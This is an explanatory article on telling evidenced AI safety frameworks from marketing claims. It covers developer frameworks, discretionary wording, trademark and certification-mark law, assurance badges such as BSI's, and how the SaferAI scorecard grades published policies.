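# Self-declared and branded AI safety frameworks: how to tell an evidenced practice from a marketing claim

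## Safety frameworks, self-declaration and the kinds of proof

An AI safety framework is a document in which an organisation says how it will identify, measure and limit the risks of its AI systems. The companies that train the most capable models publish them, and so do certifiers, consultancies, start-ups and private individuals. Anyone can write one, name it and cite it in a sales brochure. Usually the organisation that wrote the framework also declares that it conforms to the framework, which is called self-declaration or self-certification.

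Take a sentence of the kind that appears on company websites: "Our models are governed by the X Framework." A reader may take it to mean any of four things:

- A document called the X Framework exists.
- The organisation does what the document requires.
- Doing what the document requires makes harm less likely.
- Somebody independent has checked.

A link shows that a document exists, but the reader still needs to know which document and which version it is. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had two frameworks since 28 May 2026, when it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). In it, the company notes that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Its competitor Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its own policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including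 one complete rewrite.

The records that would show whether an organisation follows its safety framework (test logs, minutes, release decisions) mostly sit inside the company. A company could follow every rule it wrote and still not reduce risk, because it set its thresholds in the wrong place or because its safeguards fail under attack. A claim of independent checking needs at least the checker's name and an account of what the checker saw. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, so a sceptic can examine those details.

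The meaning of a safety claim can change with its wording without anyone lying. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) opens by describing itself as a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks". On the company's *Frontier Safety* web page, the same protocols "ensure" that its most advanced models remain reliable, thoroughly tested and aligned with human values. The web page presents the aim as a result and widens the scope from severe risks to reliability in general.

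### Four sorts of scheme

The best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The titles vary (Magic, a start-up, calls its document an AGI Readiness Policy), and readers can infer little about the contents from them.

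These documents cover less than the word "safety" suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A hospital could not use it to find out whether a chatbot gives sound advice on drug doses. OpenAI handles lesser harms under other policies.

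Management-system standards are a second kind of scheme. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for who is responsible for an organisation's AI work, how staff assess risks and impacts, and how managers review the results and correct faults. A committee wrote these requirements, so an organisation that claims conformity did not choose them, and an outside certifier can audit the organisation against them.

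A private company that offers a commercial badge writes its own criteria, checks applicants against them however it chooses, and licenses a logo for a fee. If the logo is a certification mark, trademark law puts some conditions on its owner. Badges are part of a wider market in AI assurance, which covers services that measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market and put its value at about £1.01 billion in 2024. The department called the market nascent and said firms offering independent checks make up a relatively small part of it.

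Start-ups, consultants and individuals also publish their own frameworks, often as a PDF with a copyright notice and an offer of training. Some may be more careful than those of large developers. But a consultant who builds no AI systems has nothing to apply a framework to, so there can be no record of its use until a client adopts it.

### The anatomy of a developer's framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), describes four components that a safety framework should have. The developer identifies risks, including ones nobody has listed before; states how much risk it will accept and picks measurable indicators; names its safeguards, from security against model theft to filters against misuse; and specifies who decides and who verifies. An if-then rule links these components. If an indicator of danger reaches a set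 level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the developer pauses.

OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous cyber capabilities shows the pattern. A model reaches the capability threshold, which OpenAI calls Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The required safeguard is a set of protections and security controls that meet a "Critical standard", and it applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. If OpenAI has not yet specified such controls, the consequence is that it must "halt further development".

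Under this rule, the halt lasts until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it hasn't built them, although a separate passage of the framework requires that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, let the company deploy a model above a threshold only after it had *implemented* the safeguards and carried out a follow-up assessment.

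Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest a threshold may be near. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. Its finding rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a high score alone does not trigger the rule. If safeguards are needed, a second report describes them and the group makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

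The same document gives OpenAI discretion at several points. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model's capabilities if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". It may also adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Wording that leaves an organisation free not to act is known as discretionary language. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the frameworks they read, attached to steps as important as a pause in development. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. Such wording still makes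 it hard to predict from a framework what a company will do.

A real case has since arisen under OpenAI's rule. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned training run remained on hold. Many Astra workloads had stopped until they could meet stricter security requirements, while others continued under those requirements. OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the first at that level.

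OpenAI applied its most serious label to its own product and accepted delay, which is stronger evidence than the existence of a document. Whether the partial pause amounts to the promised halt depends on when OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards, and the company did not give that date in its August post.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment (showing that something meets stated requirements), classifies assessments by the checker's relation to what is being checked. In a first-party assessment, the provider does the checking. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest does it, such as a bank that inspects a chatbot supplier before signing a contract. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The standard uses "certification" only for a third party's statement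 and "declaration" for a first party's, so the common term "self-certified" is strictly a contradiction.

First-party evidence can be quite good. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said in advance how it would judge success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. A goal with a deadline and a stated test of success is far better than a general assurance. But Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and declared the result, so a reader who doubts any of those steps has only the company's word to go on.

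Independence also comes in degrees. Organisations commonly pay the third parties that certify them, which gives the certifier a reason to keep the client happy. A consultant who writes a framework, trains a client's staff in it and then certifies the client is even less independent, because failing the client would reflect badly on the consultant's own work. For this reason, ISO's rules bar management-system certifiers from selling management-system consultancy.

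In accreditation, an authoritative body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines a certifier or laboratory and formally recognises that it is competent and impartial for particular tasks. A certifier accredited for information security is not automatically accredited for AI management, and a badge seller may have no accreditation at all.

An accredited certificate is evidence that an organisation follows a procedure, but only indirect evidence that its product is safe. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation has a working system for managing its AI risks. The audit does not require anyone to attack the model to see whether it will help a user write malware. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk within the standard, so two certified companies may reach opposite decisions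 about the same model. In product testing, by contrast, a laboratory runs stated tests on a particular version of a system and reports the results, which may no longer apply once the developer updates the system. A well-run process does carry over from one version to the next, which is why buyers value the certificate.

### AI washing and safetywashing

Two terms for misleading claims come from "greenwashing", which means making a business look better for the environment than it is. *AI washing* means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what the AI can do. Its origin is unclear, but analysts at the research firm Gartner were already using it in 2017 to criticise software vendors who labelled everything AI. *Safetywashing* means making an organisation, product or piece of research look safer, or more useful to safety, than the evidence warrants. Adam Scholl popularised the word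 among AI safety researchers with a 2022 post of that title on the forum LessWrong. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues applied it to benchmarks, arguing that developers can present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety when a "safety" test mostly measures general ability.

Both terms can apply even when every statement is true. A company can safetywash with a real, well-written framework that addresses none of the risks its customers face. But a claim is not washing merely because it lacks proof.

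### Why organisations publish before they have proof

Aviation and nuclear power built up their safety rules over decades, largely by learning from accidents. AI developers are trying to write rules for capabilities that have not yet appeared. Stelling and colleagues gave the existing frameworks low marks but accept that such marks may be natural at this stage. The Astra case supports their view. When OpenAI issued its rule in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level and could not have shown that the rule worked. Less than seventeen months later it had such a model, and a company that had waited for proof would have had no rule in place.

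Publication also exposes a company to criticism that it could otherwise avoid. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had run three days late, along with three other lapses, and said that all of them posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed evaluations are worse. Readers can debate whether that reason is sound or whether Anthropic simply extended a deadline it had missed, but only because the original interval was in writing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still describing a revision as future work.

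This defence covers only rules precise enough to break, and a promise to take "appropriate measures" is too vague for that. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks may serve better as internal tools for companies than as a means of holding them to account. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly concluded that the April 2026 version was an improvement but still relied on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability. The youth of the field excuses badge sellers less than it excuses developers, because a developer who publishes an untested rule is stating an intention, while a badge seller is telling the buyer that somebody has already checked.

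## What copyright, trademarks and certification marks show

The cover of a safety framework may carry a copyright line, a ™ or ® beside the name, the words "patent pending", a reference number called a DOI, or a seal. Some of these marks are backed by a public office, and the rest only by the owner. The offices check only narrow legal questions, such as whether a name is too close to an existing one, and do not test the framework.

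### Copyright, trademarks, patents and DOIs

In the United States, as in most countries, copyright arises automatically when an author writes down an original work, and anyone can type the © symbol. Authors can register a work by sending a copy to the US Copyright Office, where staff check that copyright covers this sort of material and that the paperwork is in order. They don't check whether the procedure described in the text works, or whether the author has ever used it.

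Copyright also protects less than the phrase "copyrighted methodology" suggests. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 102(b)) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", so a rival may follow the same steps if it describes them in its own words. The rule goes back to the 1879 Supreme Court case *Baker v. Selden*. Charles Selden had published a book that explained a new bookkeeping system and included blank ruled forms. Baker sold account books that used a similar system with the columns arranged differently, and the holder of Selden's copyright sued him. The Court held that the copyright covered Selden's explanation but left anyone free to use the system. It said that an author who wanted exclusive rights to a system had to apply for a patent, and that granting them without an official examination of whether the system was new would be "a surprise and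 a fraud upon the public".

A trademark tells buyers who a product comes from. Anyone may put ™ beside a name without applying for registration. The ® symbol means that a trademark office has registered the mark, and in the United States the owner may use it only for the goods and services listed in the registration. Before registration, an examiner searches for earlier marks that buyers might confuse with the new one and refuses names that merely describe the product. "AI Safety Framework" would probably be refused for that reason, while a made-up word is much easier to register. The examiner doesn't assess the product's quality. The list of goods and services is worth reading, because an owner may have registered a framework's name only for training courses.

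"Patent pending" means that somebody has filed a patent application, which an examiner may not have read yet. In the US, it can refer to a provisional application, which the patent office never examines on its merits and which lapses after twelve months. A granted patent means the office found the invention new, not obvious, useful and properly described. To meet the usefulness requirement, the applicant need not show that the method works better than alternatives or keeps anyone safe. A governance procedure may not qualify for a patent at all, because the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable.

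A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent reference number for a document. Zenodo, a general-purpose repository, issues one to any user who uploads a file, so a DOI doesn't show that a document was peer reviewed. Readers may assume it does because journals assign DOIs to peer-reviewed articles. Preprint servers, which host papers before journal review, do some screening for topic and form but don't referee the work. A deposit does give readers a date and a fixed text, so anybody can compare versions and see whether the author has lowered a requirement. A company can edit its own web page without leaving a trace, so changes are easier to check in a framework with a DOI.

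### Certification marks

Under US law, a certification mark is a mark that its owner lets others use to certify such things as the origin, material, quality or accuracy of their goods or services (15 U.S.C. 1127). The owner can register the mark if it exercises legitimate control over the mark's use (15 U.S.C. 1054). The applicant must file a copy of its certification standards, which the public can read.

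The law then lists four faults (15 U.S.C. 1064(5)), any one of which is a ground for cancelling the registration at any time:

- The owner does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately do so.
- The owner makes or markets goods or services that carry the mark.
- The owner lets others use the mark for some purpose other than certification.
- The owner discriminates by refusing to certify someone who meets the standard.

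The owner of a certification mark may not use it to certify its own products. If an AI developer registered a "Safe AI" seal as a certification mark and put it on its own model, a challenger could have the registration cancelled. The developer could register the seal as an ordinary trademark instead, but the seal would then only identify the company the model comes from.

Under these rules, the owner of a certification mark writes the standard and can write an easy one. The trademark office doesn't inspect the certified products or check whether the owner does. To get a mark cancelled, someone who believes it harms them must petition, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, must apply. The owner's supervision can lapse for years before that happens. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which ran a privacy seal, had skipped many of the yearly re-checks it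 promised. The statute also doesn't clearly stop an owner from selling advice to the companies it certifies. Many badges are not certification marks, which a search of the trademark register will show.

The European Union has had its own certification mark since October 2017. The owner cannot be in the business of supplying the kind of goods or services it certifies, and must file regulations that state who may use the mark, what characteristics it certifies, and how the certifying body tests those characteristics and supervises use. British law has the same requirements, but the regulations must also state the fees and a procedure for resolving disputes, and the registrar must be satisfied that the applicant is competent to certify. A reader who finds a British or EU certification mark can therefore look up how the owner is supposed to test, while an American filing may be vague about this.

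### Would an AI safety label have to meet the rules for green labels?

Since 27 September 2026 the EU has set stricter conditions for one class of label. Under Directive (EU) 2024/825, a trader may not show consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it rests on a certification scheme. The directive defines such a scheme closely:

- Its terms and requirements are public, and any trader able to comply can join on fair terms.
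- The owner consults experts and stakeholders when it writes the requirements.
- Traders who break the requirements can lose the label.
- A third party monitors compliance, and this third party is competent and independent of both the trader and the owner of the scheme.

The condition on monitoring goes well beyond trademark law, which allows the owner of a certification mark to do all the checking itself.

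No equivalent ban covers AI safety labels as a class, but an "ethical AI" badge is a borderline case. The directive covers labels that promote a business's social as well as environmental characteristics, and its recitals mention equal treatment and ethical commitments as examples. A badge for fairness in AI therefore arguably falls under the ban if consumers see it. A badge for resistance to hacking almost certainly doesn't. Neither does a badge that only business customers see, because the directive protects consumers. The ban is too recent for the courts to have settled any of this.

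Other European rules partly cover AI labels. The EU's list of unfair commercial practices already forbids traders to display a quality mark without authorisation, but it does not stop the owner of a genuine seal from granting it without checks. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to carry the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European requirements. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, however, the provider does the assessment itself, and the duties for those uses now start only in December 2027. General rules against false advertising also apply to AI labels, but only after somebody has made a misleading claim, whereas the green-label rule sets conditions that a label must meet before a trader may show it.

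### Ethicality's badge and BSI's schemes

In November 2026 Ethicality offered a badge from $300 a year. The badge had 15 requirements, and the application took about ten minutes, or forty seconds per requirement. That is enough time to state that a policy exists but hardly enough to find and attach it. The application is therefore close to a self-declaration, and what the badge adds depends on whether and how Ethicality checks the answers. A buyer could ask whether Ethicality requested documents, spoke to staff or used the system. Without those answers, the buyer can infer only that the holder applied, paid and stated that it met the 15 requirements.

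A low-priced assessment can still give customers evidence to check. ECI's *AI Governance Essentials*, a similar product, costs $349 a year and has fourteen controls, each specifying what the organisation needs to have in place and what counts as evidence for it. An executive of the organisation signs, and ECI then records a finding on every control. The customer who requested the assessment can view the findings and the supporting evidence. At that price a reviewer can't spend more than a few hours on each applicant, so the findings presumably rest on documents the applicant chose to send. The customer can still read those documents and disagree with the findings.

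BSI, the British Standards Institution, is the UK's national standards body and also sells assessments. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three AI schemes that BSI announced on 14 October 2026. One tests applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Another assesses how well an organisation manages the risks of a particular AI product. The third covers biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition.

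| Scheme | What the checker looks at | Who checks | What the holder receives | What a buyer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicality badge | An application covering 15 requirements | Ethicality | A badge, renewed yearly | The holder applied, paid and stated that it met the requirements |
| BSI performance assessment for LLMs | A finished application, including its data, prompts and guardrails | BSI | A report of results, strengths and areas for improvement | The application got the reported results on the tests BSI ran |
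| BSI risk management assessment | How the organisation finds and controls the risks of one product | BSI | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust | BSI judged the risk management for that product good enough |
| BSI biometric assessment (pilot) | Technical documents, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model and its data | BSI | Preparation for the formal EU assessment | The provider has prepared for an assessment that it still has to pass |

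All three BSI schemes have someone outside the company examine something specific, so they offer much more evidence than a ten-minute application. But the three results mean different things. The LLM service can measure the correctness of answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. According to Biometric Update, the customer gets an evaluation of results, with strengths and areas for improvement. A company whose chatbot did badly could therefore truthfully write "independently assessed by BSI" on its website, so the buyer needs to see the scores. The risk management scheme does have a pass line, since only successful organisations get the certificate, but it assesses how the organisation manages risks, and a product whose risks are well managed can still give wrong answers.

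With the biometric scheme, the risk is instead that readers mistake an assessment for formal approval under the AI Act. Only a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products under EU law, can issue the formal EU certificate. BSI and the German testing company DEKRA are still working towards that designation, although the Dutch accreditation authority accredited DEKRA in March 2026 for the same categories of system. Until a company is designated, its assessment cannot give a biometric system formal approval.

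The sales pages for the other two schemes, BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* and *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, also mention accreditation. Both list BSI's accreditation by three national bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, as a reason to choose BSI. This is relevant to BSI's general competence, but it does not mean that any of the three bodies has examined how BSI tests a chatbot.

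### One logo, several meanings

BSI's logo, the Mark of Trust, comes in several versions, each with a word showing what kind of service it covers. In its guide for clients, BSI (2025) reserves "Certified" for management systems, "Verified" for verification, "Assured" for assessment schemes that BSI itself owns, and "Kitemark" for its Kitemark certification. Only a Kitemark-certified product may carry the product logo. A company with a certified management system can put its "Certified" logo on brochures and vans, but not on its products. BSI explains a similar rule in separate guidelines for another logo, the BSI Assurance Mark, where it says that displaying the mark on a product would imply that BSI had tested the product.

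The rules are careful, and a buyer who knows them can learn a lot from one word, but most buyers don't know them, and BSI's own range makes the logo harder to interpret. All seven modules of BSI's *AI Foundation Framework* (2026) lead to the Mark of Trust. In five of them, the customer takes a course of three to four hours and fills in a self-assessment, which BSI then verifies. In the resilience module, testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The governance module has 8 controls, while the cybersecurity module has more than 90. Customers also set the level of performance they want to reach and receive a maturity rating, which a buyer can't learn from the mark alone. If a supplier says it "holds the BSI Mark of Trust for AI", a buyer can't tell from that claim whether professionals attacked its chatbot or BSI verified 8 governance controls.

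In the performance module, BSI checks claims that the manufacturer has chosen. BSI's *AI Performance* (2025) describes a service that uses metrics from international standards to verify a manufacturer's claims about its system's performance, bias and robustness. If a manufacturer claims that its system spots 80 per cent of tumours, BSI can verify that figure, but the hospital must still decide whether 80 per cent is good enough. The service ends in a confirmation letter, which *AI Performance* presents to venture capital firms as objective evidence of a start-up's technical claims. Investors should look for the numbers in that letter.

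The TÜV organisations, German testing companies that inspect everything from cars to lifts, will start a joint AI certification programme with three separately named certificates in 2027, ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports. AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk area. For AI Risk Coverage, assessors judge the risks of a specific use and check the provider's measures on paper and on site. The third certificate is called AI Assurance. Joachim Bühler, who heads the TÜV association, said that a buyer needs to know which use the testers examined and which risks they covered. Separate names help buyers identify this, provided that suppliers quote them in full.

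### "NIST certified"

Some vendors invoke the authority of a government agency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and suggests outcomes for each. NIST wrote that the actions under these functions are not a checklist, and it left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

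NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no pass mark and no procedure for certifying anyone, so a vendor that calls itself "NIST certified" under it isn't describing anything NIST has done. NIST has said of its Cybersecurity Framework that it doesn't certify or endorse products, services or implementations. The confusion is understandable, because NIST does help run a programme that validates encryption modules and issues certificates for them. An AI vendor may hold a genuine certificate for the encryption in its product, but that certificate has no bearing on how the vendor manages AI risk.

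More careful vendors write "aligned to". In May 2026 the software company Luminos.AI announced that it was the first to earn a certificate from the Ethical Tech Project (ETP), a private group. According to the press release, *Luminos.AI Becomes First Vendor Certified* (2026), ETP evaluates vendors across seven domains against "a rigorous checklist aligned to" the NIST framework. Luminos openly states in the release that NIST provides no standard for evaluating vendors of risk management tools, and that ETP wrote one to close the gap. It also points out that its chief executive, Andrew Burt, co-wrote the NIST framework, which is evidence of his expertise but doesn't make the certificate NIST's. ETP legitimately turned guidance that NIST didn't mean as a checklist into one, but the certificate is only as good as the choices ETP made in doing so. The certificate also concerns whether Luminos's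 software can help customers govern their AI, so it gives a buyer little evidence of how safe those customers' systems are.

Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, sells a mark for products that contain AI. Nemko's *AI Trust Mark* lists, as one of the mark's benefits, that it confirms alignment with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI products at every level of risk. NIST never defined how much alignment is enough, so Nemko must have set its own threshold. A buyer who wants to rely on the word "alignment" should ask Nemko what that threshold is.

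### For and against owning a framework

The marks discussed so far all give somebody control over a text, a name or a logo. This control is useful because a framework that anyone may rewrite soon exists in many versions, and a claim to follow it then means very little. IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes technical standards, released its criteria for transparency in autonomous systems under a licence that lets anyone read the text but does not allow altered versions (IEEE, 2022). The document also carries a trademark notice and a warning that it is not an IEEE standard. A company that wants the matching mark must be evaluated by assessors whom IEEE has authorised.

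Owning the logo also lets the owner police how others use it. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, licenses a logo for its independent audit scheme to companies that have passed an annual audit, firms that sell the audits, and firms that help others to pass. A customer who saw the logo on a consultancy's website might well think the consultancy had passed an audit itself. In its *Authored work acceptable use standards*, ForHumanity therefore asks licensees to make clear which of the three they are.

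This kind of control protects buyers only if the owner uses it for that purpose. Alongside its assessed mark, IEEE offers an "AI Ethics Support Badge", which IEEE's *Champion AI Ethics* invites people to add to a website or an email. They do so by copying a line of code, and anyone who uses the badge accepts its terms. The badge signals support for a cause, and IEEE presents it that way. But two suppliers can now display marks from the same respected body in their website footers when only one has had its system assessed.

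Secret criteria are a more serious problem than loose licensing. Certification exists largely because outsiders can't see into an AI system. Summarizing research by Peter Cihon and colleagues, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says it can be difficult or impossible for outsiders to judge how biased a model is or whether its developer followed certain ethical principles, and that a certificate can narrow this knowledge gap. If the criteria are also secret, buyers can't check what the certificate is based on.

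Data Science & Engineering Experts' *AI Ethics & Trustworthiness Framework*, which the US consultancy wrote and published itself, has both testable and untestable parts. The consultancy evaluates models under five headings, from empathy to the limits of a system's autonomy. It names some of its automated tests, for bias, toxicity and the diversity of responses, and promises to explain each score in plain language and publish the results. A client can check whether it does all of this. However, the consultancy also advertises its scores as repeatable and auditable while keeping its scoring logic confidential and not disclosing its reviewers. An outsider therefore can't repeat a score or tell whether a reviewer has a stake in the result.

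The consultancy says secrecy prevents gaming. This is a real concern, because developers who know the exact questions in a safety test can train a model to pass that test and nothing else. But keeping the questions secret would be enough to prevent this. A framework could still publish what it measures, how it combines the results and what counts as a pass, just as exam boards publish the syllabus and marking scheme but keep next year's paper secret.

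Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies how AI companies obtain their training data, shows how much a mark's owner can publish. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, owned by the developer, or provided for training under a contract with someone entitled to agree to that. An outsider who finds a pirated novel in a certified model's training data has shown that the certificate is wrong. The certificate does not show whether the model is safe, but its holder and its critics agree on what would count against it.

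The same approach works for a framework that a single consultant has posted as a PDF. Whether it makes claims that evidence could disprove matters more than who wrote it or how it looks. "We test for bias before release" is hard to disprove, since almost any test would satisfy it. A reader with access to the tool could check a more specific rule, such as "We do not release a hiring tool if its error rates for men and women differ by more than two percentage points on this named test." A short framework with three such rules gives a client more to check than a long one containing only principles, whether or not its name is a registered trademark.

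## How scorecards grade published safety frameworks

Several groups outside the AI companies grade published safety frameworks. The two most detailed scorecards are the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both give every company's framework low marks and rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. A customer could use the scorecards to identify frameworks that promise little, and a company near the top could cite them in its advertising, so it helps to know how the graders decide on a mark.

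### SaferAI's 65 criteria

At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks available in October 2025. Six companies that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, got no grade because they had not published a framework. SaferAI released the study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

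The researchers took their criteria from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They arranged 65 of them under four headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process), and each heading supplies a quarter of the final score. Some criteria are about organisation, such as whether a committee of the board oversees every decision involving risk. Others are technical, such as whether the company explains how it would notice that a safeguard had stopped working. For each criterion, the grader picks a mark from a fixed scale:

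| Mark | What the grader found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information |
| 50% | Adequate information, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail and an apparently complete approach |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are wider in the middle because the researchers think that graders can only make coarse distinctions there.

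One researcher graded the first three headings and another graded governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the marks and the written reasons, and the group revised them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI publishes the reasons along with the marks, so a company that thinks its marks are unfair can point to the passage it thinks the graders overlooked.

These are the results in the March 2026 version:

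| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
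| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The total is the unweighted average of the four columns. Anthropic's is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%. The median company scored 18%.

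The bottom row shows a hypothetical company that matches the highest mark any company earned on each criterion. With the usual weights, it would score 54%, three times the median. The December version gave this figure as 52%, apparently because of an error. It listed the best combined result for analysing risks as 30%, but the marks and weights in the same table give 39%.

Most companies lost marks on the same criteria. None of the twelve fully states in numbers how much risk it is willing to impose on the public, such as "less than a 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million". Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. They did much better on procedures for deciding whether a model may go ahead,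 where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%.

The scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and Google DeepMind revised its own in April. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July. The 34% score is for a policy Anthropic no longer uses, so it needs that caveat when quoted.

### What a "may" costs

Scorecards lower a company's marks for discretionary language, such as the wording Google DeepMind adopted on updating safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it *would* update a model's safety case through adversarial testing and revised analysis of threats. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market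 monitoring". The company also dropped a list of what the monitoring would draw on, such as attempted misuse and continued testing.

This clause falls under the criterion on noticing when safeguards stop working. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for the changes and gave it 50%. That score fits the scale, since the company promises some monitoring after release but doesn't commit to testing its safeguards at regular intervals.

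Several layers of weights determine how much the 50% counts toward the total. The criterion makes up 40% of a group on monitoring safeguards. The other two criteria in the group, weighted 30% each, cover whether outsiders vet the test methods and whether outsiders repeat the tests. Google DeepMind got 10% and 0% on them, so its group score is 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 23%. The group makes up 40% of the score for monitoring, which makes up half of the score for treating risks, which makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore makes up 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 2% of the total, and full marks on it would have raised Google DeepMind's total by one percentage point.

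A company can make an important promise optional with little effect on its total score. A customer who cares whether Google DeepMind will re-examine its safety cases would need to check the score for that criterion, because the overall score of 20% doesn't show this.

SaferAI's graders judge each clause in context rather than applying a fixed penalty for the word "may", and they are often fairly lenient. xAI got 50% for its emergency procedures because it describes the steps in some detail, even though it keeps discretion over every one of them. OpenAI got only 25% for promising to have outsiders repeat its tests of safeguards if it considers this necessary and good outside testing is available.

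Companies sometimes give themselves more discretion when they revise a framework. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote that it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 tied one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research to a number, such as doubling the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold if it substantially accelerates progress "from historical rates", and nobody outside the company can tell how much is substantial. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils with a role in decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".

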